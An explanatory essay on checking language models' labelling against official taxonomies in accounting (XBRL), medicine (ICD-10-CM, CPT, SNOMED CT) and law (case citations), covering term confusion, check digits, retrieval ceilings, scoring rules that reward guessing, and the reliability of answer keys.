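# Testing language models against official taxonomies in finance, medicine and law

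## How official taxonomies make an answer checkable

A taxonomy here is an official list of terms that a computer can read. Each term has an identifier, and usually a definition and links to related terms. American companies label the figures in their accounts with terms from such a list. Hospitals use several lists to turn doctors' notes into codes for diagnoses and procedures, and lawyers have a looser equivalent in citations to court decisions. Large language models can do much of this labelling, though not always correctly. Because the terms and their meanings are already settled, a researcher can check a model's answer against the list. There is usually nothing comparable for checking an essay or a piece of advice.

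If a model answers with an invented identifier, a simple lookup shows that it is not on the official list. A wrong answer that uses a real term is harder to catch.

Suppose a manufacturer owns a small bank. A note to its accounts gives total interest expense for the year as $80 million, of which $50 million went to holders of the company's bonds and $30 million to the bank's depositors. Whoever prepares the filing must tag the $80 million with a term from the official list, which contains both InterestExpense and InterestExpenseDebt. The definition of InterestExpenseDebt, which the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of American listed companies) displays with company filings, covers only "interest expense for debt". The definition of InterestExpense, as shown in a filing by the property company Veris Residential, includes interest "classified as operating and nonoperating"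 and is not limited to the cost of borrowing. The $80 million therefore belongs under InterestExpense. If it were tagged InterestExpenseDebt, an analyst's software that collects the cost of debt from thousands of filings would record $80 million for this company instead of $50 million.

A fluent reader would probably miss a mix-up between InterestExpense and InterestExpenseDebt, because the figure is right, both names are ordinary English, and the tag does not show on the printed page. Interest is what one pays on a debt, so InterestExpenseDebt sounds like a fuller name for the same thing. The SEC's *EDGAR XBRL Guide* (2024), a manual for companies that file electronically, warns that a term's name is "a mnemonic, not a definition". *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair as its example of why a list of 139 accounting tags is difficult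 for a language model. Choosing a real term that is close in name or meaning to the correct one is called term confusion, and it produces an answer that is valid but wrong.

### Company accounts: XBRL

XBRL, the eXtensible Business Reporting Language, is the international standard for business reports that software can read. Its basic unit is the fact. XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials* gives the example of Acme Inc. making a profit of $10 million in 2013. XBRL records this as a value (10 million) attached to a concept (Profit), together with the currency, the period and the company. The concept, or tag, defines what the value means. A taxonomy is a collection of concepts.

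American accounts use the US GAAP taxonomy, named after the generally accepted accounting principles. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes those principles and maintains the taxonomy, which has more than 10,000 concepts.

Each concept has a few attributes that restrict its use. The data type sets the kind of value it takes, such as money, text, a number of shares or a percentage. The period type is either "instant", for something measured on one date, such as cash in the bank, or "duration", for something that builds up over a period, such as sales. Concepts for money usually also have a balance, either debit or credit. InterestExpenseDebt, for example, is a monetary concept with a debit balance and a duration period type. According to the IFRS Foundation, the international IFRS taxonomy, which companies in many other countries use, has the same properties. A program can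 use these attributes to reject many errors automatically, such as a percentage reported under a monetary concept or a year-end balance reported under a duration concept.

Each concept also has a readable label, a definition and references to the accounting rules behind it. The references for InterestExpenseDebt lead to the part of FASB's rulebook on debt. When several concepts seem possible, the SEC's guide ranks references as the strongest evidence, followed by period type, balance and data type. Among definitions that fit, the preparer should choose the narrowest one whose scope still includes the material amounts. A company that paid interest only to bondholders would therefore have a good case for using InterestExpenseDebt on a line with the same printed words, "interest expense", so choosing the tag requires knowing what the number includes.

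In XBRL, links between concepts are stored in separate files called linkbases. Calculation links specify which items add up to which totals, with a weight of +1 or −1 for each item, so that software can do the sum. This exposes errors like the one described in *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where a company reports total cash of $100 million but the detailed figures add up to $95 million. Presentation links put the concepts in the order and indentation of a printed statement. Definition links specify which breakdowns a concept allows, such as by region or class of share, so the taxonomy doesn't need a separate concept for profit in every country.

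A tag that is missing from the US GAAP taxonomy is not necessarily an error. Companies may add concepts of their own, since accounting standards leave them some freedom in what they report. Such a tag is legitimate if the company has declared it under its own prefix, but a made-up name with the official "us-gaap" prefix is an invented identifier. Yearly changes to the taxonomy also complicate testing. The SEC accepted the 2026 version that March, according to XBRL International's *SEC accepts FASB's 2026 taxonomies* (2026). The filing agent FilePoint reports that the SEC withdrew the 2024 version on September 14, 2026.

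### Medical records: ICD-10-CM, CPT and SNOMED CT

American medicine has several code sets with different owners and purposes rather than a single equivalent. A model's result on one of them is weak evidence of how it would do on the others.

ICD-10-CM is the American adaptation of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and it exists mainly so that insurers, hospitals and statisticians can count cases the same way. Its more than 70,000 diagnosis codes form a strict tree. E11 is type 2 diabetes, E11.2 is type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, and E11.22 is type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease. A claim needs a code at the full depth of its branch, so E11.2 is only a heading and isn't valid on a bill. A new edition takes effect each October, often with a smaller update in April.

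The choice of code also depends on written guidelines that are separate from the tree. If a patient has both type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, under these guidelines the coder presumes that the two are connected unless the doctor has ruled it out. A program that relied only on the doctor's own words might assign E11.9, diabetes without complications, which is a valid code but wrong for this patient.

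Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) covers what the doctor did. The American Medical Association owns it, licenses it for a fee and revises it every January. It has about 11,000 codes, arranged in sections such as surgery and radiology. Hospitals code inpatient procedures with a different set, ICD-10-PCS. Some CPT codes differ only slightly. Codes 99213 and 99214 both describe an office visit by an established patient, and the choice between them depends on whether the doctor's decisions were of low or moderate complexity, or on how long the visit took.

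SNOMED CT is a vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts for writing the medical record, whereas ICD-10-CM classifies finished cases. A concept can have several parents, so viral pneumonia sits under both pneumonia and viral disease. It can also have defining relations, such as the part of the body affected or the organism responsible, which a program can follow to find every patient with a lung infection, for example. SNOMED International, which maintains the vocabulary, releases a new international edition every month, while the American edition appears twice a year. Retired concepts stay in the files with an inactive status, usually with a pointer to a replacement, so a checker can tell an outdated answer from an invented one.

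### Court decisions: citations

A citation to an American court decision gives the decision's location in print. In *Mitchell v. Phillips*, 596 S.W.3d 120 (Mo. 2020), 596 is the volume, "S.W.3d" is the third series of the South Western Reporter, a printed collection of decisions, and 120 is the page where the case begins. The court and year follow in brackets. A lawyer who relies on a particular passage adds a second page number, called the pincite. Judges care about these details. Dahl (2025), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook*, quotes a federal court in Ohio that could not find a case because the lawyers had left out its full date, and threatened to disregard any later citation without a pincite.

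The Bluebook is an official-looking rulebook of more than 500 pages on the form of legal citations, including how to abbreviate party names, when to use italics and where to put commas. It contains no register of cases. In his test, Dahl gave the model a case's caption, volume, reporter, first page and date, and asked only for the citation in proper form. A correct answer doesn't show that the model can tell real cases from invented ones. Checking whether a case exists requires a database of decisions, such as the commercial services Westlaw and Lexis, which don't set the rules for citation form.

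Even together, the rulebook and database are only part of a taxonomy, because they identify documents but do not define legal terms. "Negligence" has no official entry with an identifier, a definition and a parent concept, as interest expense and diabetes do. Publishers have built subject indexes, the best known being West's Key Number System, but these are finding aids, and no court has to accept an index heading as a statement of the law. What a case stands for depends on the text of the opinion and how later courts have interpreted it. Checks against the rulebook and database can therefore show that a model has found a real case, but not that it has chosen the right legal concept, which a check against XBRL or SNOMED CT can at least sometimes show.

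### Levels of checking

An answer in one of these systems has to clear several hurdles, and the cost of checking rises sharply along the way.

A code given as an answer must be well formed. ICD-10-CM codes begin with a letter followed by a digit, so a program can reject 1E1.22 from its pattern alone, without checking the code list. Some identifiers, including those in SNOMED CT, end in a check digit that makes most typing errors detectable.

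The identifier also has to exist. In Dahl's example, a model that should have written 596 S.W.3d 120 wrote 596 S.W. 120. This looks like a citation, but the first series of the South Western Reporter stopped at volume 300, so volume 596 does not exist. (596 S.W.2d would have been a real volume from decades earlier.) A program can check existence too, if it has the whole list of identifiers. The lists for the US GAAP taxonomy and ICD-10-CM are free to download. Nobody has a complete list of case law, and a decision missing from one database may be in another, so a failed lookup is weaker evidence that the model invented the citation or code in law than in accounting or medicine.

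An identifier also has to be current, so checking it takes a date as well as a list. M54.5 was the ICD-10-CM code for low back pain until October 2021, when three more specific codes replaced it, and a program that knows the date of the visit will catch the old one. A change of meaning under the same name is harder to catch. The old definition of InterestExpense, still visible in a filing on the SEC's website, was the same as that of InterestExpenseDebt without the words "for debt". *Interest Expense Operating and Nonoperating* (2024), from the American XBRL consortium XBRL US, explains that FASB widened the definition in 2024 and added two new concepts, InterestExpenseOperating and InterestExpenseNonoperating. Almost all companies had been using the old concept on their main statements. A model trained on older filings will keep proposing InterestExpense, and a lookup will keep passing it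 because the name still exists. XBRL US has a committee that writes automatic rules for such cases. One rule flags InterestExpense when a company counts it as part of its nonoperating income, but it can detect this only from the company's own calculation links.

Term confusion arises in judging whether a concept fits the facts. Ye and colleagues give the example of a "$16.0 million Tranche A loan facility". The word "facility" can lead a model to choose the concept for the maximum a company may borrow under a credit line. But a tranche of a term loan is a specific debt with a fixed principal, so the right concept is DebtInstrumentFaceAmount. The attributes don't distinguish the two concepts, since both are for money on a given date. They wouldn't help with the manufacturer and its bank either, because InterestExpense and InterestExpenseDebt have the same data type, balance and period. Someone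 has to read the sentence, and sometimes the note behind it. The SEC's guide says twice that deciding whether a reference or definition fits "requires judgment".

Finally, the source has to support the claim it is cited for. Dahl mentions *Bowles v. Russell*, 551 U.S. 205 (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that a prisoner's filing was too late even though he had met the deadline a lower court set. A brief might cite *Bowles* for the claim that a litigant may safely rely on a judge's extension of time. The case is real, the citation is in perfect form, and no later decision has overruled it, but the claim is close to the opposite of what the Court decided. A pincite makes the error easier to find because the reader has to check one page instead of the whole opinion, but somebody still has to read that page.

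A program with the official files can check a label's form and existence, and usually whether it is current, without opening the document. Someone has to read the document to judge fit and support. Test designers usually avoid this step by using an answer key, which consists of the tags the company filed or the codes human coders assigned. The program then compares the model's choice with the key, but the key still depends on someone's judgment. Human coders often disagree, so the key is much less official than the taxonomy.

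### What the tests measure

In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without documents, search or tools. *FinTagging* (2025), which tests how well language models tag company accounts, includes a closed-book version in which the model assigns tags from its "internal understanding" of the 2024 taxonomy. In the retrieval version, a search first finds 200 candidate tags, and the model picks one. Retrieval is the most common form of grounding, which means making a model consult or choose from the official source instead of relying on memory. Grounding can be looser, as when the model is allowed but not required to look up a code, or stricter, as when software blocks any answer that is not on the official list.

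A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by reporting that it cannot verify what it has found. A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. The distinction matters because a person will look into a blank, whereas a definite wrong code is usually accepted without review.

The usual scores do not capture it well. Precision is the share of the answers given that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

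F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two hypothetical models each have 100 figures to tag, and each figure has one correct tag. The first tags all 100 and gets 80 right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. The second tags 80, abstains on the rest and gets 72 right, so its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.72 and its F1 is also 0.80. The two would tie on a leaderboard ranked by F1, but an accountant who has to sign the filing would not regard them as equals, because the first assigned 20 wrong tags and the second only 8.

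Grounding a model in the official list can make it more accurate and still leave more errors in the finished filing. Suppose that a model tags 100 figures from memory and gets 20 wrong, 15 of them with tags that do not exist and 5 with real tags that do not fit. Looking up each tag in the official list catches the 15, and a person corrects them, so 5 errors reach the finished filing. Now suppose that the model has the list, cannot use any tag that is not on it, and gets only 12 wrong. Accuracy has risen from 80 to 88 per cent, but the lookup catches none of the 12 errors because they are all real tags. Unless somebody rereads the filing, it goes out with 12 errors instead of 5.

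Experiments are needed to show whether real systems behave like this and, in particular, whether grounding reduces confident errors overall or mainly removes the ones that were easiest to spot. We first need to know whether tests against official taxonomies are good tests, since a model can fail one because the answer key is wrong or pass one because the filings that supply the answers were in its training data.

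## What formal argument can guarantee

Some facts about grounding follow from arithmetic, before anyone runs an experiment. Every code or tag that a model gives is either an invented identifier, valid but wrong, or right. If h, w and p are the shares of the three groups, then

h + w + p = 1

If a model assigns 100 codes, of which 15 are invented, 40 are valid but wrong and 45 are right, a program that deletes every code missing from the official list leaves 85 codes, 40 of them wrong. The error rate falls from 55 per cent to 47 per cent. In general, if h is the share of codes that are invented and w is the share that are valid but wrong, the error rate after this filter is w/(1 − h), and the filter catches h/(h + w) of the errors, here 15 out of 55. The better a model knows the official list, the fewer codes it invents and the fewer errors the filter can catch.

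Deleting the 15 codes leaves 15 blanks, and a hospital might prefer to have the model try again until it produces a code on the list. If the new codes are as good as the model's other valid codes, about 8 of the 15 will be right and 7 wrong, for a total of 47 wrong codes. But models probably invent codes mostly where they know least. If all 15 new codes are wrong, the total is back at 55, and a look-up can no longer find any of the wrong codes.

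### Check digits

A program can spot most invented SNOMED CT identifiers without looking them up. The identifier for myocardial infarction (a heart attack) is 22298006. The digits 22298 are the item number, 00 marks a concept from the international edition, and the final 6 is a check digit, which a program can recompute from the digits before it.

A simple checksum would add up the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. Addition ignores order, so the checksum would be the same if a typist entered 89 for 98, and the error would go undetected. SNOMED CT uses a method that Jacobus Verhoeff published in 1969, which replaces addition with an operation in which order matters. The operation comes from the ten symmetries of a regular pentagon (five rotations and five reflections), numbered 0 to 9. Order matters because turning a pentagon and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping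 it and then turning it.

The program reads the identifier from right to left and replaces each digit with another, using a table that depends on the digit's position. It then combines the new digit with a running total, using the table of pentagon symmetries. The identifier passes if the total ends at 0, as it does for 22298006. For 22289006, with the 9 and the 8 swapped, the total ends at 3. The method catches every error in a single digit and every swap of two neighbouring digits. According to SNOMED International's *Check-digit*, it is meant to detect typing and transmission errors.

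An invented identifier can pass the check by chance. Whatever the earlier digits are, exactly one of the ten possible final digits passes, so a model that picks the final digit at random will pass one time in ten. The number 22289008 passes, for example, whether or not SNOMED International has ever assigned it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the invented identifiers in most of its tests failed the check, more than the 90 per cent expected from random digits. One possible reason is that many were real identifiers with a digit changed. About 4 per cent of the distinct identifiers the models gave without retrieval were real but retired, and a retired identifier still has a correct check digit. Only a look-up in the current list can settle whether an identifier exists and is still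 in use. ICD-10-CM codes and XBRL tags have no check digit, so a look-up is the only test of whether they exist.

### A proof about ICD-10 codes

Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, builds a look-up into a system that codes hospital notes and proves that the system never assigns an invented code, which Yu calls a Type I hallucination. A Type II hallucination is a real code for a condition that the patient does not have.

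The system gets its candidate codes from a table that links medical phrases to codes and from BioMistral-7B, a small medical language model that reads the note. Each candidate then has to pass five checks:

1. The code is in the official ICD-10 code book.
2. The note contains evidence for it.
3. The note does not negate it, as in "no evidence of pulmonary embolism".
4. The condition is present now and not only in the patient's history.
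5. The code does not conflict with another under the official exclusion rules.

Let C be the set of codes in the code book and A the set of codes that the system assigns to a note. The system assigns a code only if it passes all five checks, and only members of C pass the first check. Every code in A is therefore in C, so none is invented.

This is correct, but it doesn't depend on anything about the language model, the note or medicine. It would also hold for a program that drew codes at random from the code book, or for one that never assigned any. The result also depends on which file serves as C. With last year's file, the system could assign codes that have since lapsed. If the file includes headings such as E11.2, the system could assign those too, although an insurer would reject them.

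Yu also uses a proof of the same form to show that every assigned code has supporting evidence in the note, where "evidence" means whatever the second check accepts. That check relies on a similarity score with a cut-off. Yu acknowledges that the checks on evidence, negation and timing are heuristics, which may reduce Type II errors but give no guarantees about them.

Yu then tested the system on 5,000 notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. The system invented no codes. Its precision was 88 per cent (the abstract gives 92), so 12 per cent of the codes it assigned were real but wrong for the note, and its recall was 82 per cent. For comparison, Yu also tested a simple program with rules for 38 conditions. It invented no codes either, but 60 per cent of those it assigned were wrong.

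Yu also compared Hybrid-Code with ClinicalBERT, an older language model, after training it further on the same kind of notes. Of ClinicalBERT's codes, 85 per cent were right, 8 per cent were invented and 7 per cent were valid but wrong, compared with 12 per cent valid but wrong for Hybrid-Code. Deleting the invented codes would have raised ClinicalBERT's precision to 92 per cent (85 out of 92), but its recall was only 72 per cent. On these figures, Hybrid-Code's advantage is that it finds more of the codes, though the ones it assigns are somewhat less reliable than ClinicalBERT's would be without the invented ones.

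The measurements are unreliable. Yu reports that 90 per cent of GPT-4's codes at one setting were right and 18 per cent were invented, which adds up to 108 per cent. When Yu switched off only the negation check, 8 per cent of Hybrid-Code's codes were invented, although according to the proof the code-book check should have prevented this. The answer key is also weak, because MIMIC-III uses the older ICD-9 codes and only about a quarter of the official conversions to ICD-10 are exact.

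### The ceiling on retrieval

Retrieval narrows the choice before the model answers. Let c be the chance that the right entry is among the candidates that the search returns, and s the chance that the model picks the right entry when it is there. If the model has to choose from the candidates, it cannot be right when the right entry is missing, so

accuracy = c × s + (1 − c) × 0 = c × s

If the search finds the right entry for 80 figures out of 100 and the model picks it in 90 per cent of those cases, accuracy is 72 per cent. Even a perfect model could not exceed 80 per cent. The formula does not assume that the search and the choice are independent, because s covers only the cases where the search found the right entry.

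Each further step multiplies the chance of success by another factor. In the retrieval pipeline of Born and colleagues, the model first finds the medical phrases in a note. A search then returns the five SNOMED CT concepts whose names are closest to each phrase, and the model picks one. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time when the earlier steps had succeeded, the pipeline would find the right concept for 73 per cent of the phrases.

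A longer list of candidates raises c, the chance that the list contains the right tag, but it usually lowers s, the chance that the model then picks that tag, because the list contains more tags similar to the right one. Suppose that with a list of 5, c is 70 per cent and s is 90 per cent, giving an accuracy of 63 per cent. With a list of 200, the length used in *FinTagging*, c might rise to 95 per cent and s fall to 60 per cent, which would lower accuracy to 57 per cent. Neither c nor s alone is therefore enough to determine whether a longer list improves accuracy.

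The ceiling also does not determine what kind of errors remain. In the example with 72 right answers, the right entry was missing in 20 cases, and the model picked a neighbouring entry in the other 8. A model that must always choose gives 28 valid but wrong answers. If it can reply "none of these", and always does so when the right entry is missing, it gives 8 wrong answers and 20 blanks. Accuracy is 72 per cent either way. A model that can also answer from memory may exceed the ceiling, since it will sometimes recall an entry that the search missed, but it can then invent identifiers again.

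### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so those 20 blanks count the same as wrong answers. The look-up filter doesn't raise accuracy either, because the model with 45 right codes out of 100 still has 45 after the program deletes the invented ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models keep guessing because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability q of being right, answering scores q points on average and abstaining scores none. A model therefore gets the highest average score by always answering, even with a one-in-fifty chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used tests that the paper examines mark answers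 simply as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

Many tests of tagging and coding use F1, which does charge something for wrong answers, though not much. If a model gives A answers, R of them right, and the answer key contains G, then F1 = 2R/(A + G). One more answer with a probability q of being right changes the expected score to 2(R + q)/(A + G + 1), which is higher whenever

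q > R/(A + G) = F1/2

A model with an F1 of 0.80 therefore gains from any guess that is more than 40 per cent likely to be right. The threshold is lower for weaker models, and at an F1 of 0.30 it is only 15 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points while "I don't know" still scores 0. Answering is then worthwhile when

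q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties.

The penalty separates the two hypothetical models that tied on F1 earlier. The first has 80 right and 20 wrong tags, and the second has 72 right, 8 wrong and 20 blank. The first has higher plain accuracy, but at a threshold of 0.75, where each wrong tag loses 3 points, it scores 80 − 60 = 20 and the second scores 72 − 24 = 48.

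The same rule appears in several forms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies scores by (1 − t), so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets the penalty at 4 points, which makes answering worthwhile from 80 per cent confidence, and applies it to commercial retrieval systems without telling them about the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the underlying idea to a 1970 paper by Chow.

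### Objections and replies

The argument about guessing shows what a model should do to maximise its score. It doesn't prove that models guess because of how popular tests are scored, which is an empirical claim.

A penalty also helps only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes this point about its own rule, which gives the model an incentive but no knowledge. Models also do not necessarily act on a threshold stated in the question. In Moon's experiments, 12 small open models abstained far more when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed their behavior.

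*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that grading encourages guessing, but argues that grading amplifies hallucination, some of which is guaranteed anyway by fundamental limits and flawed data. Kalai and colleagues partly agree. They prove that a base model, one trained only to reproduce the patterns of its training text, must make errors if its probabilities are well calibrated. For arbitrary facts, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. SNOMED CT identifiers are arbitrary in this sense, since the number for heart attack, 22298006, can't be inferred from anything about the condition.

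"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is not inevitable for every system. A program with a fixed database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program would be of little use to a hospital whose notes contain phrases missing from the database. The counterexample shows that a system can avoid errors by abstaining, but not how many questions it could still answer.

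Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad. In coding, a valid but wrong code is worse than an invented one, because a look-up catches only invented codes. A tester could penalise valid but wrong codes more heavily, but would have to decide how much more, and the right figure depends on who uses the codes and for what. Kalai and colleagues give the same reason for not trying to match penalties to real-world harm, and prefer a threshold that is openly stated even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

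Penalties for wrong answers also depend on the answer key being right. Suppose 10 of the 100 entries in a key are wrong, and a model that knows every correct code takes the test. It earns 90 points and gets 10 penalties. At a threshold of 0.9 each penalty is 9 points, so the model scores 0, the same as a model that leaves every question blank.

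## How far the answer keys can be trusted

An answer key could plausibly have one wrong entry in ten. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) had clinical coders audit 225 diagnosis codes that other professionals had assigned for testing language models. The auditors rejected 23.

Most answer keys come from records made for other purposes. Companies tag their accounts because the SEC requires it, hospitals code their records to get paid, and judges cite cases to justify a ruling. In the usual hospital routine, according to *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, the physician often enters preliminary codes during the visit and a coder later checks them against the whole chart. All these people stop when the answer is good enough for its purpose. A judge who has found one case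 supporting a point has no reason to list the others, and a coder has no reason to record a second code that would also have been acceptable.

### Hospital codes

Many tests of medical coding use MIMIC-III, which holds records from a Boston hospital for 2001 to 2012, or its successor MIMIC-IV. The codes in both are the ones the hospital assigned. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, point out that nobody had validated the MIMIC-III codes. They used a program that recognises medical terms to find diagnoses in the lists that most discharge summaries contain, and compared its output with the hospital's codes for the 400 most frequent diagnoses. Where the program found a diagnosis that the hospital had not coded, a qualified coder and a doctoral student checked up to ten examples per code and judged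 the program correct in 88 per cent of them. Searle and colleagues conclude that the hospital left out some of the most common codes in up to 35 per cent of the cases where they belonged.

The check covered only one part of each summary, and the hospital may have left out some codes on purpose. A full recoding would be more conclusive, but Searle and colleagues estimate that it would take about 115 weeks and cost about $316,000, with two coders each reading all 52,726 summaries at five minutes and $3 per summary.

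MIMIC-IV's coders worked from the full chart, but the public release leaves out some of the documents they used. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) notes that many codes therefore have no support in the text that a model reads. In a sample of 94 MIMIC-IV notes used in *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), the median number of codes per note was 13. If 3 of a note's 13 codes rested on unreleased documents, a model that read the note perfectly would find only the other 10, for a recall of 77 per cent and an F1 of 0.87. A model could score higher only by guessing further codes that tend to occur with those 10.

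### How often coders agree

Shing and colleagues compared two sets of ICD-10-CM codes for the same 110 outpatient notes. For the first set, two coders worked on each note and a third person settled their differences. For the second, a single coder worked on each note. The overlap on each note, measured as the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 73 per cent. Shing and colleagues then removed every code that their auditors considered indefensible, which was 23 of 225 in the first set and 31 of 228 in the second. The overlap rose only to 77 per cent.

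Most of the disagreement was therefore between codes that the auditors accepted. For one patient with constipation, one coder chose K59.00 (constipation, unspecified) and the other K59.09 (other constipation). One also recorded the patient's quadriplegia, and the other recorded that the patient had not been vaccinated against COVID-19. The two sets had no code in common, but a professional auditor found all four defensible.

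Shing and colleagues attribute much of this to coding style, meaning a coder's or hospital's habits about what to code. They described each source of codes by ten habits, such as whether coders record only the main complaint or every problem in the note, and put the description in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.8. On one collection of outpatient notes, the model's F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.55. On the 110 notes, scored against the adjudicated set, it rose from 0.48 to 0.70. On the same notes, a description with every habit set to its most expansive level lowered F1 to 0.28. The model was the same throughout, so much of its score depended on whether the prompt accurately described the habits behind the key.

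The evidence that style is the full explanation is weaker. On inpatient notes from MIMIC-IV, F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.46 with matched descriptions. The ten habits were also almost the same in the two sets of codes for the 110 notes, although a quarter of the codes differed. Shing and colleagues infer that the two teams have habits that the list misses. Some of the remaining difference could equally be chance, because a coder may not always choose the same one of two acceptable codes. Nobody tested this by having the coders code the notes again.

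Other studies support this, though they measure agreement differently. In *RuCCoD* (2025), three medical professionals independently assigned ICD-10 codes to the same 500 Russian records and agreed on 50 per cent of the codes, though three people are less likely to agree than two. *Exploring the Consistency, Quality and Challenges in Manual and Automated Coding* (2023) compares two coders who translated diagnoses in outpatient letters into SNOMED CT. They matched exactly in 73 per cent of cases, with 82 per cent where a single finding captured the meaning and only 8 per cent where it took several. In 95 per cent of all cases, their choices were on average no more than three steps apart in the SNOMED CT network. Their disagreements were therefore usually between neighbouring concepts, which is the kind of choice that tests of term confusion assess.

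Agreement improves when coders have fewer codes to choose from or more training together. Several studies measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses* reports that two raters using a fixed framework of 105 codes for family doctors' diagnoses reached a kappa of at least 0.81 on 69 of the codes. In *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, a trial of the newer ICD-11, two professional coders reached only 0.50 on the patient's main condition after 40 charts, even though the comparison ignored finer subdivisions such as the type of heart attack. Further training and discussion took them above 0.8.

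Some of what coders learn in such training is local convention. For *MDACE* (2023), a set of MIMIC charts in which coders marked the evidence for each code, two coders first worked separately on the same three charts. Their initial agreement was low, partly because some coders recorded symptoms and the external causes of injuries, which are not essential for billing, while others left them out. Agreement was high after they reviewed their differences. A language model that has never been given their convention will lose points for breaking it.

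### Tags in company filings

XBRL US ran an automatic check on about 3,400 early filings and found 18,695 errors, just over 1 per cent of the 1.6 million tagged facts, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The 1 per cent is best read as a minimum, because the program could not detect every kind of error. XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* reports at least one error in 34 per cent of recent filings around 2020. The two figures are compatible, because an average filing in the first check contained more than 400 facts, so a low error rate per fact can still leave many filings with at least one error.

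Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, compiled from SEC staff comments and other commentary, lists choosing the wrong official tag first. A Journal of Accountancy article on early filings gives the example of a company that tags its petroleum inventory as "Inventory, Finished Goods" although the taxonomy has a narrower concept for it. If that filing serves as the key, a model that picks the narrower, more accurate concept is marked wrong. Numbers can be wrong too. *SEC Staff* (2025), on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes an SEC reminder about a company that reported $78 million on the page and $78 in the XBRL data.

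Needless custom tags are second on Cooley's list. Under the rule quoted in the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a company must create its own tag "if and only if" the standard list has no appropriate one. XBRL US (2025) reports that custom tags made up 18 per cent of the total in 2023 and 17 per cent in 2024. Those figures include legitimate custom tags, and the SEC does not estimate how many were avoidable. Some evidently were. According to *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025), companies with excessive custom tags were more likely to receive comment letters from the SEC, and companies under such scrutiny reduced the share of custom tags in later filings.

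A test that accepts only official tags usually has to drop figures with custom tags. It then loses the cases that would show whether a model can abstain, because the best answer for those figures may be that no official tag fits.

### Right answers marked wrong

Errors in the answer key don't affect the count of invented identifiers, which requires only the official list, but they can cause correct answers to be counted as valid but wrong.

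Some answers differ from the key only in their level of detail. When Born and colleagues tested Amazon's medical coding service, it often gave an acceptable concept that was broader or narrower than the one in the key, such as "Adverse reaction" for "Adverse reaction to drug". *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) also accepted codes that matched the key one or two levels further up the ICD-10-CM tree, which raised the F1 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.43 to as much as 0.54. But this looser rule also accepts term confusions, the errors that matter most here, such as I11.9 (hypertensive heart disease without heart failure) for I11.0 (the same disease with heart failure), or the code for pain in the right knee for the code for pain in the left.

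In law, the usual problem is that the answer key lists only one of several equally good citations. *Bowles v. Russell* appears at 551 U.S. 205, 127 S. Ct. 2360 and 168 L. Ed. 2d 96, because several publishers print the Supreme Court's decisions. A program that compares the model's text with the judge's will reject two of these three parallel citations. A table of equivalents solves that, but it is harder to give credit for a different case that supports the same point. A judge might cite *Bowles* for the point that a court cannot hear an appeal filed after the legal deadline. A model might instead cite *Griggs v. Provident Consumer Discount Co.*, 459 U.S. 56 (1982), in which the Court had already called the deadline "mandatory and jurisdictional". A lawyer would accept either, but if the key lists only *Bowles*, the model scores the same as if it had cited an irrelevant case.

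Finally, the official list may have changed since someone wrote the key. The ICD-10-CM code for multiple sclerosis was G35 through September 30, 2025. The next day it was split into several codes, including G35.A for the relapsing-remitting form and G35.D for cases where the type is unspecified (AHA Coding Clinic, *New/Revised ICD-10-CM Codes*, 2025). The American Psychiatric Association's *Listing of DSM-5-TR Diagnoses and Updated ICD-10-CM Codes* (2025) gives G35.D as the replacement for G35. If a test uses notes from 2024 and the codes assigned at the time, a model that answers G35.D is marked wrong even when that is the current code. A model that answers G35 is marked right, although the code is no longer valid (Provider magazine, *ICD-10-CM Updates Impacting Long Term Care*). To correct the key, someone has to reread the notes, because replacing every G35 with G35.D would give the wrong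 code for notes that mention relapsing-remitting disease, which now need G35.A.

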